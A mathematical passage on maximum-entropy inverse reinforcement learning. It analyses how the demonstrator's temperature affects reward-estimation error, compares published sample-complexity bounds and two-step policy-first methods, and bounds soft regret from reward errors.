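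β / √(n p(1 − p)) = 2β cosh(θ/2β) / √n.

The second form uses p(1 − p) = 1/(4 cosh²(θ/2β)), where cosh x = (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/2. As the temperature rises, the factor β grows and the factor cosh(θ/2β) falls, so the error is smallest at an intermediate temperature. Setting the derivative to zero, with x = θ/2β, gives x tanh x = 1, so x ≈ 1.20 and β ≈ 0.417 θ. For θ = 1, the smallest standard error is about 1.51/√n, near β = 0.42, where the demonstrator takes the better action about 92% of the time.

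The table gives the values for θ = 1 and n = 1,000, calculated directly from the formulas and not taken from a published study.

| β | Probability of the second action | Expected number of times it appears | Standard error of θ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000045 | 0.05 | Estimate infinite in 96% of samples |
| 0.2 | 0.0067 | 6.7 | 0.078 |
| 0.42 | 0.085 | 85 | 0.048 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 269 | 0.071 |
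| 10 | 0.475 | 475 | 0.63 |

At β = 10, the first action has a probability of 0.525, which is 0.025 above an even split. The standard error of p̂ is 0.016, so the preference is hard to distinguish from indifference, and the reward estimate has about a 5% chance of having the wrong sign. For large β, the standard error of the reward estimate is close to 2β/√n, so the number of choices needed for a given accuracy grows with β². Reaching a standard error of 0.05 takes about 900 choices at β = 0.42 and 160,000 at β = 10.

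The estimate fails differently at β = 0.1, where the demonstrator takes the first action all 1,000 times in 96% of samples, making θ̂ infinite. If the second action appears once, θ̂ is 0.1 × log 999 = 0.69, and further appearances lower it, so no finite estimate from a sample of this size reaches the true value of 1. Bounding θ replaces each infinite estimate with the bound the analyst chose, so with B_θ = 2 the estimate would be exactly 2 in 96% of samples.

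For small β, the required number of choices scales roughly as β² exp(θ/β), so halving a low temperature can increase it far more than doubling a high one. At β = 0.1, a standard error of 0.05 would require about 88,000 choices, and the second action would appear in about four of them. At β = 0.05, the second action would appear on average once in about 485 million choices.

A better estimator would not remove this U shape. Each choice carries Fisher information p(1 − p)/β² about θ, so by the Cramér–Rao inequality, no unbiased estimator can have a variance below β²/(n p(1 − p)).

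The shape depends on the gap between the two actions' rewards. If θ were 0, the standard error would be 2β/√n, so a lower temperature would always reduce it. The same is true if the second action has a known reward of 1, equal to the unknown θ. At β = 0.1 the demonstrator then chooses each action equally often, and 1,000 choices give a standard error of 0.006, much less than the smallest value in the table. At a low temperature, choices are therefore very informative when the two rewards are close, but provide almost no information when one action is clearly better.

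In a linear model, a weight learned from one decision applies to all the others, so the data can help estimate the reward even for actions the demonstrator avoids. A driver may never take a 40-minute detour, but choices between routes that differ by one minute can still reveal the weight on time. A weight remains hard to estimate when its feature only ever distinguishes an action the demonstrator avoids.

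### Exponentially rare actions

The same calculation works for any number of actions. Let Γ be the difference between the largest and smallest soft action values Q in a state with |A| actions. The probability of the worst action is 1 divided by the sum of exp((Q(a) − Q_min)/β) over all actions. The worst action contributes 1 to this sum and each of the others contributes at most exp(Γ/β), so its probability is at least

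1 / (1 + (|A| − 1) exp(Γ/β)).

The probability is exactly this low when all the other actions tie for best. With ten actions, Γ = 1 and β = 0.1, it is about one in 200,000.

If every state offers the same number of actions, Γ is at most 2B_φB_θ, because the total remaining reward lies between −B_φB_θ and B_φB_θ, and the most entropy the demonstrator could still collect is the same after every action. The exponent can therefore include the feature and parameter bounds, divided by β.

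Suppose now that a feature equals 1 for the worst action and 0 for the others, in a problem with a single decision. If q is the probability of that action, the curvature in the direction of its weight is q(1 − q)/β. When q is small, estimating the weight to within ε, with the other weights known, takes about β²/(ε²q) choices. In the worst case this is

n ≈ β² (|A| − 1) exp(Γ/β) / ε².

The curvature cannot shrink much faster than this. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that moving the weights by Δ changes the curvature in any direction by a factor of at most exp(B_A‖Δ‖/β). B_A bounds the length of the feature advantages summed along a trajectory, and can be set to 2B_φ when the dynamics are deterministic and 2TB_φ in general. Starting from θ = 0, where the policy is uniform, this gives a lower bound on the curvature at any θ. In the two-action example B_A is 1, and the bound is p(1 − p)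 ≥ exp(−θ/β)/4 for positive θ. At low temperatures p(1 − p) is close to exp(−θ/β), about four times the bound.

### An explicit exponential constant

A published bound for maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning contains such an exponential. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, mainly study rewards learned from people's comparisons between options. They treat a demonstration as a choice of one trajectory out of all those possible from the same starting state, and they describe their result as the first sample complexity bound for the maximum-entropy method. It assumes deterministic transitions and a temperature of 1. Apart from a regularisation term, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ the error is at most

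C · M · √((d + log(1/δ))/n) / γ, with γ = exp(−4LB)/2.

C is a universal constant, M is the largest number of possible trajectories from any starting state, L is the largest length of a feature vector and B is the bound on the length of θ. The constant 1/γ therefore grows exponentially with LB. Since the error is proportional to 1/γ, the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy grows as exp(8LB). In a footnote, Zhu and colleagues explain that using a temperature β other than 1 is equivalent to dividing the reward by β, which changes the exponent from 4LB to 4LB/β.

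The printed exponent may be too small for long trajectories. L bounds the features of a single step, but the proof applies the resulting bound to rewards summed over a whole trajectory. The corresponding proof for comparisons between two trajectories does include the number of steps in the exponent. The formula is consistent if L instead bounds the features summed over a trajectory, as B_φ does.

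In other respects the bound is very loose. With L = B = 1 and β = 0.1, the factor exp(4LB/β) is about 2 × 10¹⁷, while the corresponding factor in the exact standard error of the two-action example, exp(θ/2β), is 148. Much of the difference arises because the proof divides the noise in the gradient by the curvature, using the worst-case small value for the curvature but a fixed upper limit for the noise. At low temperatures both are small, since a demonstrator who almost always does the same thing produces little noise. The factor M, which is about a million with two actions and 20 steps, makes the bound looser still. Zhu and colleagues note that M can be much larger than d, and suggest that splitting each observation into pairwise comparisons could reduce the dependence on M.

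A tighter analysis could reduce the exponent, but it could not remove the exponential for this measure of error, because the norm gives equal weight to every pair of possible trajectories from the observed starting states. A mistake about a trajectory that the demonstrator takes once in a million attempts counts as much as a mistake about a common one.

### Why a curvature-weighted bound can look harmless

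Weighting the error by the curvature removes its exponential dependence on the temperature. In the two-action example, the squared standard error is β²/(n p(1 − p)) and the curvature is p(1 − p)/β, so p cancels in their product, which is β/n. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend this result to d weights in their fast-rate theorem, where "fast" means that the squared error shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n. For deterministic dynamics and a well-specified model, the theorem gives a squared curvature-weighted error of order βd/n, and they prove that no estimator can improve on this order.

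By this measure, the error falls steadily as β falls. For n = 1,000, the square root of β/n is 0.1 at β = 10, 0.032 at β = 1 and 0.01 at β = 0.1. However, 96% of the estimates at β = 0.1 are infinite. The curvature there is only 0.00045, so an error of 1 in θ, as large as θ itself, has a curvature-weighted size of about 0.02. The corresponding bound on the squared Euclidean error is of order βd/(nλ*). This bound is again U-shaped in β, because λ* falls roughly as 1/β at high temperatures and can fall exponentially at low ones.

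The fast-rate theorem's small bound also applies only when n exceeds a multiple of 1/(βλ*), where the multiple depends on the features, the number of weights and the confidence level. In the two-action example, 1/(βλ*) equals 1/(p(1 − p)), which is about 5 at β = 1 and 22,000 at β = 0.1. The minimum sample size in this example therefore grows roughly exponentially in 1/β, which the rate βd/n does not show.

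Random transitions can bring an exponential into the rate itself. In general, the fast rate is d*/n, where d*, the effective dimension, is the trace of the covariance matrix of the feature returns times the inverse curvature matrix at the best-fitting parameter. For a well-specified model, this gives

d* = β (d + tr(Σ_dyn Σ_act⁻¹)).

Σ_act is the part of the feature-return covariance that comes from the demonstrator's choices, and Σ_dyn is the part from chance. As β falls, the choices of a demonstrator with clear preferences vary less, so Σ_act can shrink exponentially, while Σ_dyn need not shrink at all. Suppose that in the two-action example a fair coin toss also adds one unit of the feature on heads, whatever the demonstrator does. Σ_dyn is then 0.25, and the effective dimension is 2.3β at β = 1 and about 5,500β at β = 0.1.

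This penalty applies only to the min-max estimator. The coin tosses don't affect the likelihood estimator, and when the model is well specified, classical large-sample theory gives it an effective dimension equivalent to βd. The likelihood estimator still has no information about actions that never appear in the data.

### Demonstrators with different temperatures

Demonstrations often come from several people who share a reward but pursue it with different consistency. If each demonstrator k is soft-optimal with a known temperature β_k, combining their demonstrations causes no error in the limit of unlimited data, because each demonstrator's average log-likelihood is highest at the true θ, and so the sum is too. Multiplying θ and all the temperatures by the same number still changes no one's behaviour.

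Assuming the wrong temperatures causes an error that more data does not remove. Suppose θ = 1 and two demonstrators, with temperatures 0.5 and 2, each make the same large number of choices. They take the first action 88% and 62% of the time, respectively. An analyst who pools the data and assumes β = 1 for both estimates θ as 1.11. An analyst who distinguishes the demonstrators but swaps their temperatures estimates it as 0.43. The likelihood gradient weights each person's choices by the inverse of the assumed temperature, so the second analyst gives most weight to the more erratic demonstrator and attributes that person's near-indifference to a small difference in reward.

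Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, construct a case where the fitted reward ranks the actions in the wrong order. There is one state and there are two actions, and the first action is truly better. Rewards are nonnegative and add up to 1, so the difference Δ between the first and second rewards lies between −1 and 1. One good demonstrator takes the first action with probability 1 − δ, for a small δ, while m bad demonstrators always take the second. Before fitting, the analyst assigns a temperature β_g to the good demonstrator and β_b to the bad ones, based on a declared upper limit on how suboptimal each is. (Kim and colleagues use β for the inverse of the temperature.)

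With σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the derivative of the summed log-likelihood is

(1 − δ − σ(Δ/β_g))/β_g − (m/β_b) σ(Δ/β_b).

The good demonstrator can contribute at most 1/β_g to this derivative, while each additional bad demonstrator subtracts from it. For any C below 1, the derivative is negative at Δ = −C once

m ≥ (β_b/β_g) · σ(C/β_g)/σ(−C/β_b).

The log-likelihood is concave, so every maximiser then lies at −C or below, and the fitted reward favours the wrong action by at least C. For example, if β_g = 0.1, β_b = 10 and C = 0.5, 204 bad demonstrators are enough, even though the analyst has assigned them a temperature 100 times that of the good demonstrators.

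Kim and colleagues contrast this with their own method, which keeps every reward under which each demonstrator stays within the declared limit. The limit for the bad demonstrators is 1, which excludes no rewards, so the number of bad demonstrators doesn't affect the result. Under every reward that remains, always taking the first action is within 3δ of optimal. This guarantee requires valid limits from outside the data. The remaining rewards may also be uninformative, since a reward that is equal for both actions always satisfies the limits. Kim and colleagues treat choosing a useful reward from the set as a separate problem.

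The construction shows something narrower than a general failure of maximum-entropy methods with mixed demonstrators. It uses the demonstrators' exact action frequencies, so the error is a bias, not an effect of small samples. The number of bad demonstrators depends on the temperatures, so every assignment of temperatures fails on some dataset, but no single dataset makes every assignment fail. Kim and colleagues also measure C under the recovered reward. The true loss from always taking the second action is the true difference in reward, which could be small.

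The bad demonstrators do not fit the model, because they never take the better action, whereas a soft-optimal demonstrator would take it more than half the time at any temperature. If every demonstrator were soft-optimal for the same reward, each would take the first action more than half the time, so the derivative at Δ = 0 would be positive for any assigned temperatures. Wrong temperatures could then distort the size of the estimate in this two-action problem, as in the swap above, but with enough data they could not reverse its sign.

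The proposition also does not cover methods that estimate the temperatures together with the reward, but joint estimation would not help on this dataset if the temperatures have to be positive. Under the correct ranking of the actions, the model can give a bad demonstrator's choice a probability of at most 50%, which it approaches at a very high temperature. Under the reversed ranking, it can predict all the bad demonstrators almost perfectly with a temperature near zero, and only the good demonstrator is limited to 50%. The reversed ranking therefore has the higher likelihood when the bad demonstrators outnumber the good one.

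## What if the policy is estimated first and the reward computed from it?

The min-max and likelihood estimators search over reward weights and must solve the soft Bellman equations for each candidate to predict the demonstrator's behavior. Estimating the policy first avoids this search. Every reward that produces a policy π has the form β log π(a | s) + f(s) − γ E[f(s') | s, a], so an analyst with a good estimate of π only has to choose the state function f.

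The first step is ordinary supervised learning, known in this setting as behaviour cloning. From a recording of N steps, the analyst picks the policy π̂ that minimises

−(1/N) Σ_t log π(a_t | s_t)

over some class of policies, which could be a table of probabilities or a neural-network classifier. The likelihood estimator minimises the same quantity, but only over policies that are soft-optimal for a reward in the linear class. Behaviour cloning needs neither a reward nor the transition probabilities.

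The second step adds a shaping term to β log π̂. When f = 0, this term is zero, so β log π̂ is itself a compatible reward for the estimated policy. Because shaping doesn't affect how policies compare, this reward is good enough for ranking them in the original environment, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out. But it is a poor guide to the demonstrator's motives because its soft value is zero in every state, which makes actions taken for future benefit appear immediately rewarding.

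### Errors in small probabilities

The slope of β log p is β/p, so the logarithm magnifies errors in small probabilities. At β = 1, estimating a probability of 0.50 as 0.49 lowers the reward by 0.02. Estimating 0.02 as 0.01 lowers the reward by 0.69, and estimating 0.02 as zero makes the reward minus infinity. Methods of this kind therefore set a minimum α for the estimated probabilities.

How much a rare action adds to the reward error depends on the norm. Suppose the demonstrator visits a state v times and takes some action there with probability q. The standard error of the logarithm of the action's observed frequency is about √((1 − q)/(qv)), which is 0.32 for q = 0.001 and v = 10,000. The largest-entry norm includes this error in full. The demonstrator-weighted norm multiplies its square by q, so the action contributes β²(1 − q)/v to the squared reward error. The total over all |A| actions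 is β²(|A| − 1)/v, however rare any of them is.

This calculation assumes that every action has appeared often enough for its estimate to be roughly right. Belomestny and colleagues cover the other cases with an inequality between the squared error in log π̂ and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the quantity that behaviour cloning minimises. Let t = π(a | s)/π̂(a | s), which is at most 1/α because of the floor. For every such t,

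t (log t)² ≤ (log(1/α) + 2)(t log t − t + 1).

For t ≥ 1 this follows from log t ≥ 2(t − 1)/(t + 1). For t below 1 it holds because 2(t log t − t + 1) − t (log t)² has derivative −(log t)² and reaches zero at t = 1. Averaging both sides over actions drawn from π̂ gives

E_π[(log π − log π̂)²] ≤ (log(1/α) + 2) · KL(π, π̂).

If π̂ is close to π, the true ratio of the two sides is about 2. The term log(1/α) accounts for estimates that give some action far too low a probability. It grows slowly as α shrinks, and the whole factor is 8.9 when α = 0.001.

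### Why an orthogonal projection does not amplify the error

Belomestny and colleagues choose f by least squares. Their target is the least-squares reward r_LS, and the estimate r̂ applies the same rule to π̂. If the analyst knows the transition probabilities and ρ, the demonstrator's long-run distribution of states and actions, the orthogonal projection Π onto the space of shaping terms is the same in both cases, so

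r̂ − r_LS = (I − Π)(β log π̂ − β log π).

Removing an orthogonal projection cannot lengthen a vector, so the reward error is at most the error in β log π̂, with both measured in the demonstrator-weighted norm. The error in the estimate of f can be larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). This factor does not appear in the reward bound because the reward depends on f only through the difference f(s) − γ E[f(s') | s, a], where most of the error in f cancels.

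Combining this with the inequality above gives their main bound. Up to a universal constant, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖r̂ − r_LS‖²_ρ ≤ β² (log(1/α) + 2) · [Δ + C·τ_mix/N].

Δ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's policy and the best policy in the class (plus any penalty for complexity), and doesn't shrink with more data. C grows in proportion to the number of free parameters in the class and contains logarithms of N, 1/δ and 1/α. The mixing time τ_mix accounts for dependence between successive steps.

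A low temperature loosens this bound much less than it increases the Euclidean error in θ̂. The class can contain the demonstrator's policy only if α is no larger than that policy's smallest action probability, which can be exponentially small. At low temperatures log(1/α) is then about Γ/β, where Γ is the spread of the soft action values. The bound contains at most three factors of log(1/α), including those inside C, so for fixed N it grows no faster than Γ³/β, rather than exponentially. As with the curvature-weighted norm, this is because actions that the demonstrator hardly ever takes get hardly any weight.

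### Smooth value functions and neural networks

A table of probabilities is useless if the state is continuous, because the demonstrator never visits exactly the same state twice. For continuous states, Belomestny and colleagues assume that the soft action values are smooth functions of the state and fit them with sparse neural networks. Let m be the number of state coordinates, k the smoothness (roughly the number of bounded derivatives), and K a bound on the size of the action values and these derivatives.

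The rate comes from balancing two errors. A network needs on the order of ε^(−m/k) parameters, up to logarithms, to approximate the action values to within Kε. An error of that size in the action values costs at most about K²ε²/β² in Kullback–Leibler divergence, while estimating the parameters costs about |A| ε^(−m/k) τ_mix/N. Setting the two equal, and multiplying by β² to pass from the policy to the reward, gives a squared reward error of order

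K^(2m/(m+2k)) · (β² |A| τ_mix/N)^(2k/(m+2k)),

up to powers of log N and a smaller term for the confidence level. Belomestny and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order in N for a closely related problem.

If the number of parameters is fixed, halving the error takes four times as much data. With four state coordinates and k = 2, the exponent on 1/N is 1/2, and halving the error takes 16 times as much data. With ten coordinates, the exponent is 2/7, and it takes 128 times as much. The theorem applies to the exact maximum-likelihood network of a prescribed size, which gradient descent may not find. The proof also treats the temperature β as fixed, so the power of β in the formula does not describe what happens as β approaches zero.

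### Unknown transitions

The projection requires the expected value of f at the next state and the distribution ρ, and an analyst who has only a recording knows neither. Belomestny and colleagues approximate functions of the state by combinations of a fixed number of basis functions, such as polynomials or splines. This turns the least-squares problem into a finite system of linear equations whose coefficients are averages over the demonstrator's transitions. Some coefficients also involve an average over the demonstrator's actions in a given state, and for that average they use π̂ in place of the demonstrator's true policy. They solve the system by stochastic approximation, reading a second, independent recording one transition at a time and updating two groups of unknowns at different speeds.

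The total error comes from the estimated policy, the limited basis, the substitution of π̂ into the coefficients and the incomplete convergence of the algorithm. The bound above covers the first of these. The other three do depend on the discount factor, because projecting onto a slightly wrong space is less stable than projecting onto the right one. If two operators differ by η and neither reduces the norm of any function to less than 1 − γ times its original value, the projections onto their ranges can differ by 2η/(1 − γ).

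The bound on the error from substituting π̂ contains 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which is 10,000 at γ = 0.9. It also contains the inverse fourth power of the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that weights the basis functions by action probabilities. If some action never has a probability above 0.01, this eigenvalue is at most a hundredth of its unweighted counterpart, which can multiply the bound by 10⁸. The computable version therefore depends exponentially on 1/β again. These are worst-case constants, and the actual error could be far smaller, but Belomestny and colleagues include no experiments section to compare them with.

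### Fixing the average reward in each state

GenPQR, the method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, chooses f by using outside knowledge of the reward. The analyst specifies a reference distribution μ over actions and the average reward g under it:

Σ_a μ(a | s) r(s, a) = g(s) in every state s.

If μ puts all its weight on one action, g is the known reward of that action, for example zero if the action is to do nothing. If μ is uniform and g is zero, the rewards in each state add up to zero.

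Inserting the formula for the compatible rewards into this condition gives

f(s) = g(s) − β Σ_a μ(a | s) log π(a | s) + γ E_μ[f(s')],

where E_μ averages over the next state when the action comes from μ. This is the Bellman equation for the value of a fixed policy, and it has exactly one bounded solution. GenPQR solves it through an action-value function Q(s, a), the expected discounted total of β log π − g after taking action a in state s and following μ from then on. The reward is Q(s, a) − Σ_{a'} μ(a' | s) Q(s, a') + g(s).

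Regression is enough to estimate Q. Starting from Q = 0, the algorithm repeatedly computes

β log π̂(a | s) − g(s) + γ Σ_{a'} μ(a' | s') Q(s', a')

for each recorded transition and fits a new Q to these numbers. It uses the recorded next states and needs no model of the transitions.

If the true reward satisfies the normalisation, GenPQR converges to it, whereas the least-squares rule usually converges to a different reward. However, GenPQR is more sensitive to errors in π̂. In the two-state example with β = 1 and γ = 0.9, suppose π̂ is exact in x but gives the first action a probability of 0.78 instead of 0.731 in y. The demonstrator-weighted error in β log π̂ is then 0.061. The table shows how this error affects each rule's reward estimate when the transition probabilities and ρ are known.

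| Rule for choosing the reward | Recovers the plain reward from the exact policy | Reward error |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | No | 0.058 |
| Rewards add up to zero in each state | No | 0.089 |
| Second action has reward zero | Yes | 0.238 |

The last rule recovers the plain reward from an exact policy, but multiplies the policy error by 3.9. Always taking the second action means staying in y, so the error for that action enters f(y) at every later step, with weights that sum to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The estimated rewards of the first action are 1.18 in x and 1.45 in y, instead of 1 in both.

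The general bound for GenPQR splits the error accordingly. In the norm weighted by the observed states and actions,

‖r̂ − r‖ ≤ √C_{μ/π} · { error in Q̂ + (1 + γ √C_cov/(1 − γ)) · ‖β log π̂ − β log π‖ }.

With β log π̂ taken as given, the error in Q̂ comes from the regressions. The factor 1/(1 − γ) comes from summing repeated mistakes, as in the example. C_{μ/π} is the largest ratio of μ(a | s) to π(a | s), so it is finite only if the demonstrator sometimes takes every action that the reference policy μ takes. C_cov multiplies C_{μ/π} by two ratios for states. One is finite only if the data include the states that μ visits in the long run, and the other only if μ keeps returning to the states that follow those in the data.

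These coverage conditions are sufficient but not necessary. With a uniform μ, the constants in the two-state example allow the policy error to grow by a factor of 29, but the actual factor in the table is 1.45. If μ always takes the second action, it never returns to x, so C_cov is infinite and the theorem gives no bound, although the actual error is only 0.238.

A more detailed bound adds a factor of √(2/p) to the policy error, where p is the smallest probability in either π or π̂. This factor becomes large when the demonstrator is nearly deterministic, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. The logarithmic inequality of Belomestny and colleagues would work better here, since it applies to the same average over the demonstrator's actions. With a probability floor of 0.001, it multiplies the Kullback–Leibler divergence by 8.9 instead of 2,000.

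### Experiments with GenPQR

The experiments use simulated soft-optimal demonstrators in an environment with five continuous state coordinates, a discount factor of 0.9 and an action whose reward is known to be zero. Each trajectory has ten steps, and each result is an average over 100 random seeds. The main comparison is with DeepPQR, an earlier method by Sinong Geng and colleagues that estimates values from the transitions in which the demonstrator took the zero-reward action.

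With five actions and 1,000 trajectories, GenPQR had a mean squared reward error of 0.37 when it started from behaviour cloning. When it started from a policy learned by an adversarial imitation method, its error was 0.63, compared with 0.79 for DeepPQR. Using the logarithm of that adversarial policy directly as the reward gave an error of 3.40, so most of the improvement came from choosing the right reward among those compatible with the policy, not from predicting actions better. Using boosted decision trees instead of neural networks for the regression raised GenPQR's error to 1.07.

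A maximum-entropy baseline had an error of 1.17, but this is weak evidence about the estimators with linear rewards. The baseline used a neural network to estimate soft action values, and the experiment scored those values as if they were rewards. Soft action values also include the value of future states, so the baseline would have been at a disadvantage even with unlimited data.

With 2,500 trajectories, raising the number of actions from 5 to 40 cut transitions with the zero-reward action from about 6,400 to 800. DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR, which learns from transitions with every action, stayed below 0.5. Another test, with 20 actions, used a separate dataset that recorded states and noisy rewards but not actions. This dataset gives the average reward under the demonstrator's own policy, so μ can equal π. With 5,000 such trajectories the error was 0.21, compared with 0.44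 for GenPQR using only the zero-reward action. Using the true π and g reduced the error to 0.10, so errors in those inputs caused about half of the 0.21.

### Planning over a shorter horizon

Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also bound the reward error by the error in an estimated policy, but they use a different model of the demonstrator. Theirs is optimal and deterministic, so it never takes a second-best action, and β log π plays no part. They treat the discount factor as a choice: the demonstrator uses γ₀, while the learner fits a reward and plans with some γ̂ ≤ γ₀. For rewards between 0 and R_max, they bound the learned policy's loss of value in any state by

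2R_max b/(1 − γ̂)² + R_max (γ₀ − γ̂)/((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂)), with b = √(log(S|Π|/(2δ))/(2N)).

S is the number of states and |Π| is the number of policies that are optimal for some reward at γ̂. A longer horizon increases the first term, which represents overfitting, and reduces the second, which represents short-sighted planning. For fixed b, the sum is smallest at 1 − γ̂ = 4b, provided this lies between 1 − γ₀ and 1. The best horizon is then intermediate, and it gets longer with more data.

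The theory only weakly supports this conclusion. At γ₀ = 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100 R_max, and for b = 0.1 the bound is never below 98.75 R_max. Xu and colleagues also argue that |Π| grows steeply with γ̂, but their definition doesn't support this. A reward of 1 for following a given deterministic policy and 0 otherwise makes that policy optimal at every discount factor, so the class contains every deterministic policy at every γ̂.

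The step from policy error to reward error has a further gap. It shows that some reward compatible with the estimated policy is close to the true one, with an error only where the estimated policy includes an action that the demonstrator never takes. If the demonstrator is deterministic and the policy is estimated by majority vote over its actions, this error is zero for any sample, because the estimate is correct in every state in the data and assigns no action elsewhere. But an algorithm may pick a different compatible reward, and the bound does not cover the error of that reward.

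The experiments are more persuasive. Xu and colleagues ran a linear-programming method and a maximum-entropy method on four grid tasks with γ₀ = 0.99, drawing ten environments for each task. They tried 20 discount factors, chose among them using a held-out 20% of the data, and counted the states in which the learned policy's action differed from the demonstrator's. For both methods and all amounts of data, the best discount factor was below 0.99, and the one chosen with held-out data did nearly as well. But with the linear-programming method, the best discount factor fell sharply and then rose as data increased, which the bound does not predict. Counting wrong actions also does not measure the loss of value or the error in the reward.

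This remedy would be hard to apply to the two-step method. For a soft-optimal demonstrator, the reward β log π̂ is compatible with π̂ at every discount factor, so all discount factors fit the data equally well unless the analyst restricts the reward.

### Linear rewards or direct policy estimation

Linear estimators also get their main advantage from being restricted to a few features. For a well-specified linear reward with d weights and deterministic transitions, the fast rate corresponds to a demonstrator-weighted squared error in β log π of order β²d/N. For a table of probabilities, averaging the single-state calculation over S states gives β²S(|A| − 1)/N. On a road map with 1,000 junctions, three turns at each and ten features, d is 10 and S(|A| − 1) is 2,000, so the table needs about 200 times as much data for the same accuracy. The table also contains no information about junctions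 the demonstrator never reached, whereas a weight on travel time applies there too.

Those savings depend on the features being right. Suppose a demonstrator makes one-step choices in two equally common states and prefers the first action by 1 in one state and the second action by 1 in the other. If the reward model has a single feature that marks the first action, the fitted weight converges to zero, and the analyst concludes that the demonstrator is indifferent. A policy fitted separately in each state recovers both preferences.

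Direct policy estimation also has an advantage over the min-max estimator when transitions are random, because behaviour cloning, like the likelihood estimator, takes the visited states as given. Unlike the likelihood loss, the behaviour-cloning loss for a tabular policy stays convex in the log-odds of the actions even when transitions are random. With plenty of data and one action whose reward is known, estimating the policy first can recover a reward that no short list of features would describe. If no action's reward is known, the estimated policy is still accurate, but the computed reward depends on the rule for choosing f.

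## How much value does an error in the reward cost a soft-optimal policy?

The usual reason for recovering a reward is to compute a policy from it. Suppose that the demonstrator's policy π is soft-optimal for the true reward r, and that the learner's policy π̂ is soft-optimal for the recovered reward r̂, with the same β and in the same environment. Write

J(r, π) = E_π[Σ_t r(s_t, a_t)] + β·Ent(π)

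for a policy's expected reward plus β times its entropy. The soft regret is J(r, π) − J(r, π̂), the learner's loss under the true reward when entropy counts. It is never negative, because π maximises J(r, ·). The plain value gap is the difference in expected reward alone. It can be negative, because the demonstrator gives up some reward in exchange for randomness and the learner may give up less.

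### The simulation lemma for rewards

For a fixed policy, an error of at most ε in every entry of r̂ changes the expected reward over T steps by at most Tε. With discounting, the bound is ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ).

This is the reward part of the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. The full lemma has a second term for errors in the transition probabilities, which is zero when the environment is fixed and known. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the second term is often far too large and derived a bound that is exact, including the constants. If the transition probabilities are correct, their bound reduces to ε/(1 − γ), so the reward part of the original lemma was already as tight as possible. For example, if a state always leads back to itself and its reward is 1 in one model and 1 − ε in the other, its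 two values differ by exactly ε/(1 − γ).

### From one policy to two

Soft regret compares two policies under one reward, whereas the lemma compares one policy under two rewards. Adding and subtracting the values under r̂ connects them:

J(r, π) − J(r, π̂) = [J(r, π) − J(r̂, π)] + [J(r̂, π) − J(r̂, π̂)] + [J(r̂, π̂) − J(r, π̂)].

The middle bracket is at most zero, because π̂ is soft-optimal for r̂. In each of the other two brackets, the policy is the same on both sides. Entropy depends only on the policy, so it cancels, and what remains is a difference in expected reward of at most Tε. Hence

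soft regret ≤ 2Tε, or 2ε/(1 − γ) with discounting.

Lobel and Parr give this argument for policies that maximise reward alone, and say that similar results are common in inverse reinforcement learning. The version with entropy comes from a direct calculation, not from their paper.

For a linear reward, the two outer brackets add up to (θ − θ̂)·(φ(π) − φ(π̂)). Each feature expectation has length at most B_φ, so

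soft regret ≤ 2B_φ ‖θ − θ̂‖.

This can be much smaller than 2Tε when a feature is nonzero on only a few steps. For example, if the only feature marks arrival at a destination, B_φ is 1 however long the trip is.

The factor of 2 is necessary when β is small. Suppose two actions have true rewards of 0.19 and 0, and the recovered rewards are 0.09 and 0.10, so each is wrong by 0.1. At β = 0.001, the learner almost always takes the second action, and its soft regret is about 0.19, just below the limit of 0.2. At β = 1, the same errors give a soft regret of only 0.005, because the learner's policy and the optimal policy are both close to an even split. The learner takes the better action 49.75% of the time instead of 54.7%.

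Shaping can also make the bound much larger than the actual soft regret. The plain and shaped rewards in the earlier two-state example differ by up to 10, so with γ = 0.9 the bound allows a soft regret of 200. The actual soft regret is zero, because the two rewards produce the same policy. Measuring ε from the learned reward to the nearest reward equivalent to the true one avoids this problem, and the bound still holds because the soft regret is the same under all equivalent rewards.

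### How far the action probabilities can move

A worst-case error in the reward also limits how much the policy can change. At the last step, Q_T is just the reward, so it changes by at most ε. The soft maximum increases with each action value, and raising all of them by some amount raises it by the same amount, so V_T also changes by at most ε. Each earlier step adds at most another ε. At step t, both Q_t and V_t have therefore changed by at most (T − t + 1)ε. Since log π_t(a | s) = (Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s))/β,

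|log π_t(a | s) − log π̂_t(a | s)| ≤ 2(T − t + 1)ε/β ≤ 2Tε/β.

With 20 steps, ε = 0.01 and β = 1, no action's probability changes by a factor of more than e^0.4, or about 1.5. At β = 0.1, the limit is e^4, or about 55. The same reward error can therefore change action probabilities by a much larger factor in a nearly deterministic policy than in a random one.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the log-probability of a whole trajectory changes by at most B_A ‖θ − θ̂‖/β, where B_A is the earlier bound on summed feature advantages (2B_φ for deterministic dynamics). In the deterministic case, the log-probability of a trajectory from a given start is (θ·φ(τ) − J(θ))/β, and neither θ·φ(τ) nor J(θ) can change by more than B_φ ‖θ − θ̂‖. The changes for individual actions mostly cancel along a trajectory, so they do not add up to T times the limit for one action.

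These bounds apply to every action and trajectory, including those that rarely occur. Soft regret is an average over what the learner does, so it can be much smaller than the bounds.

### Soft regret is a divergence

For a single decision, the derivation of the soft Bellman equations showed that any mixture p of the actions falls short of the soft value V by β·KL(p, π). Over several steps, the learner incurs this shortfall in every state it visits. Let W_t(s) be the learner's expected reward plus β times entropy from step t onwards under the true reward, and V_t(s) the optimal soft value. Then

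V_t(s) − W_t(s) = β·KL(π̂_t(· | s), π_t(· | s)) + E_π̂[V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) − W_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) | s_t = s].

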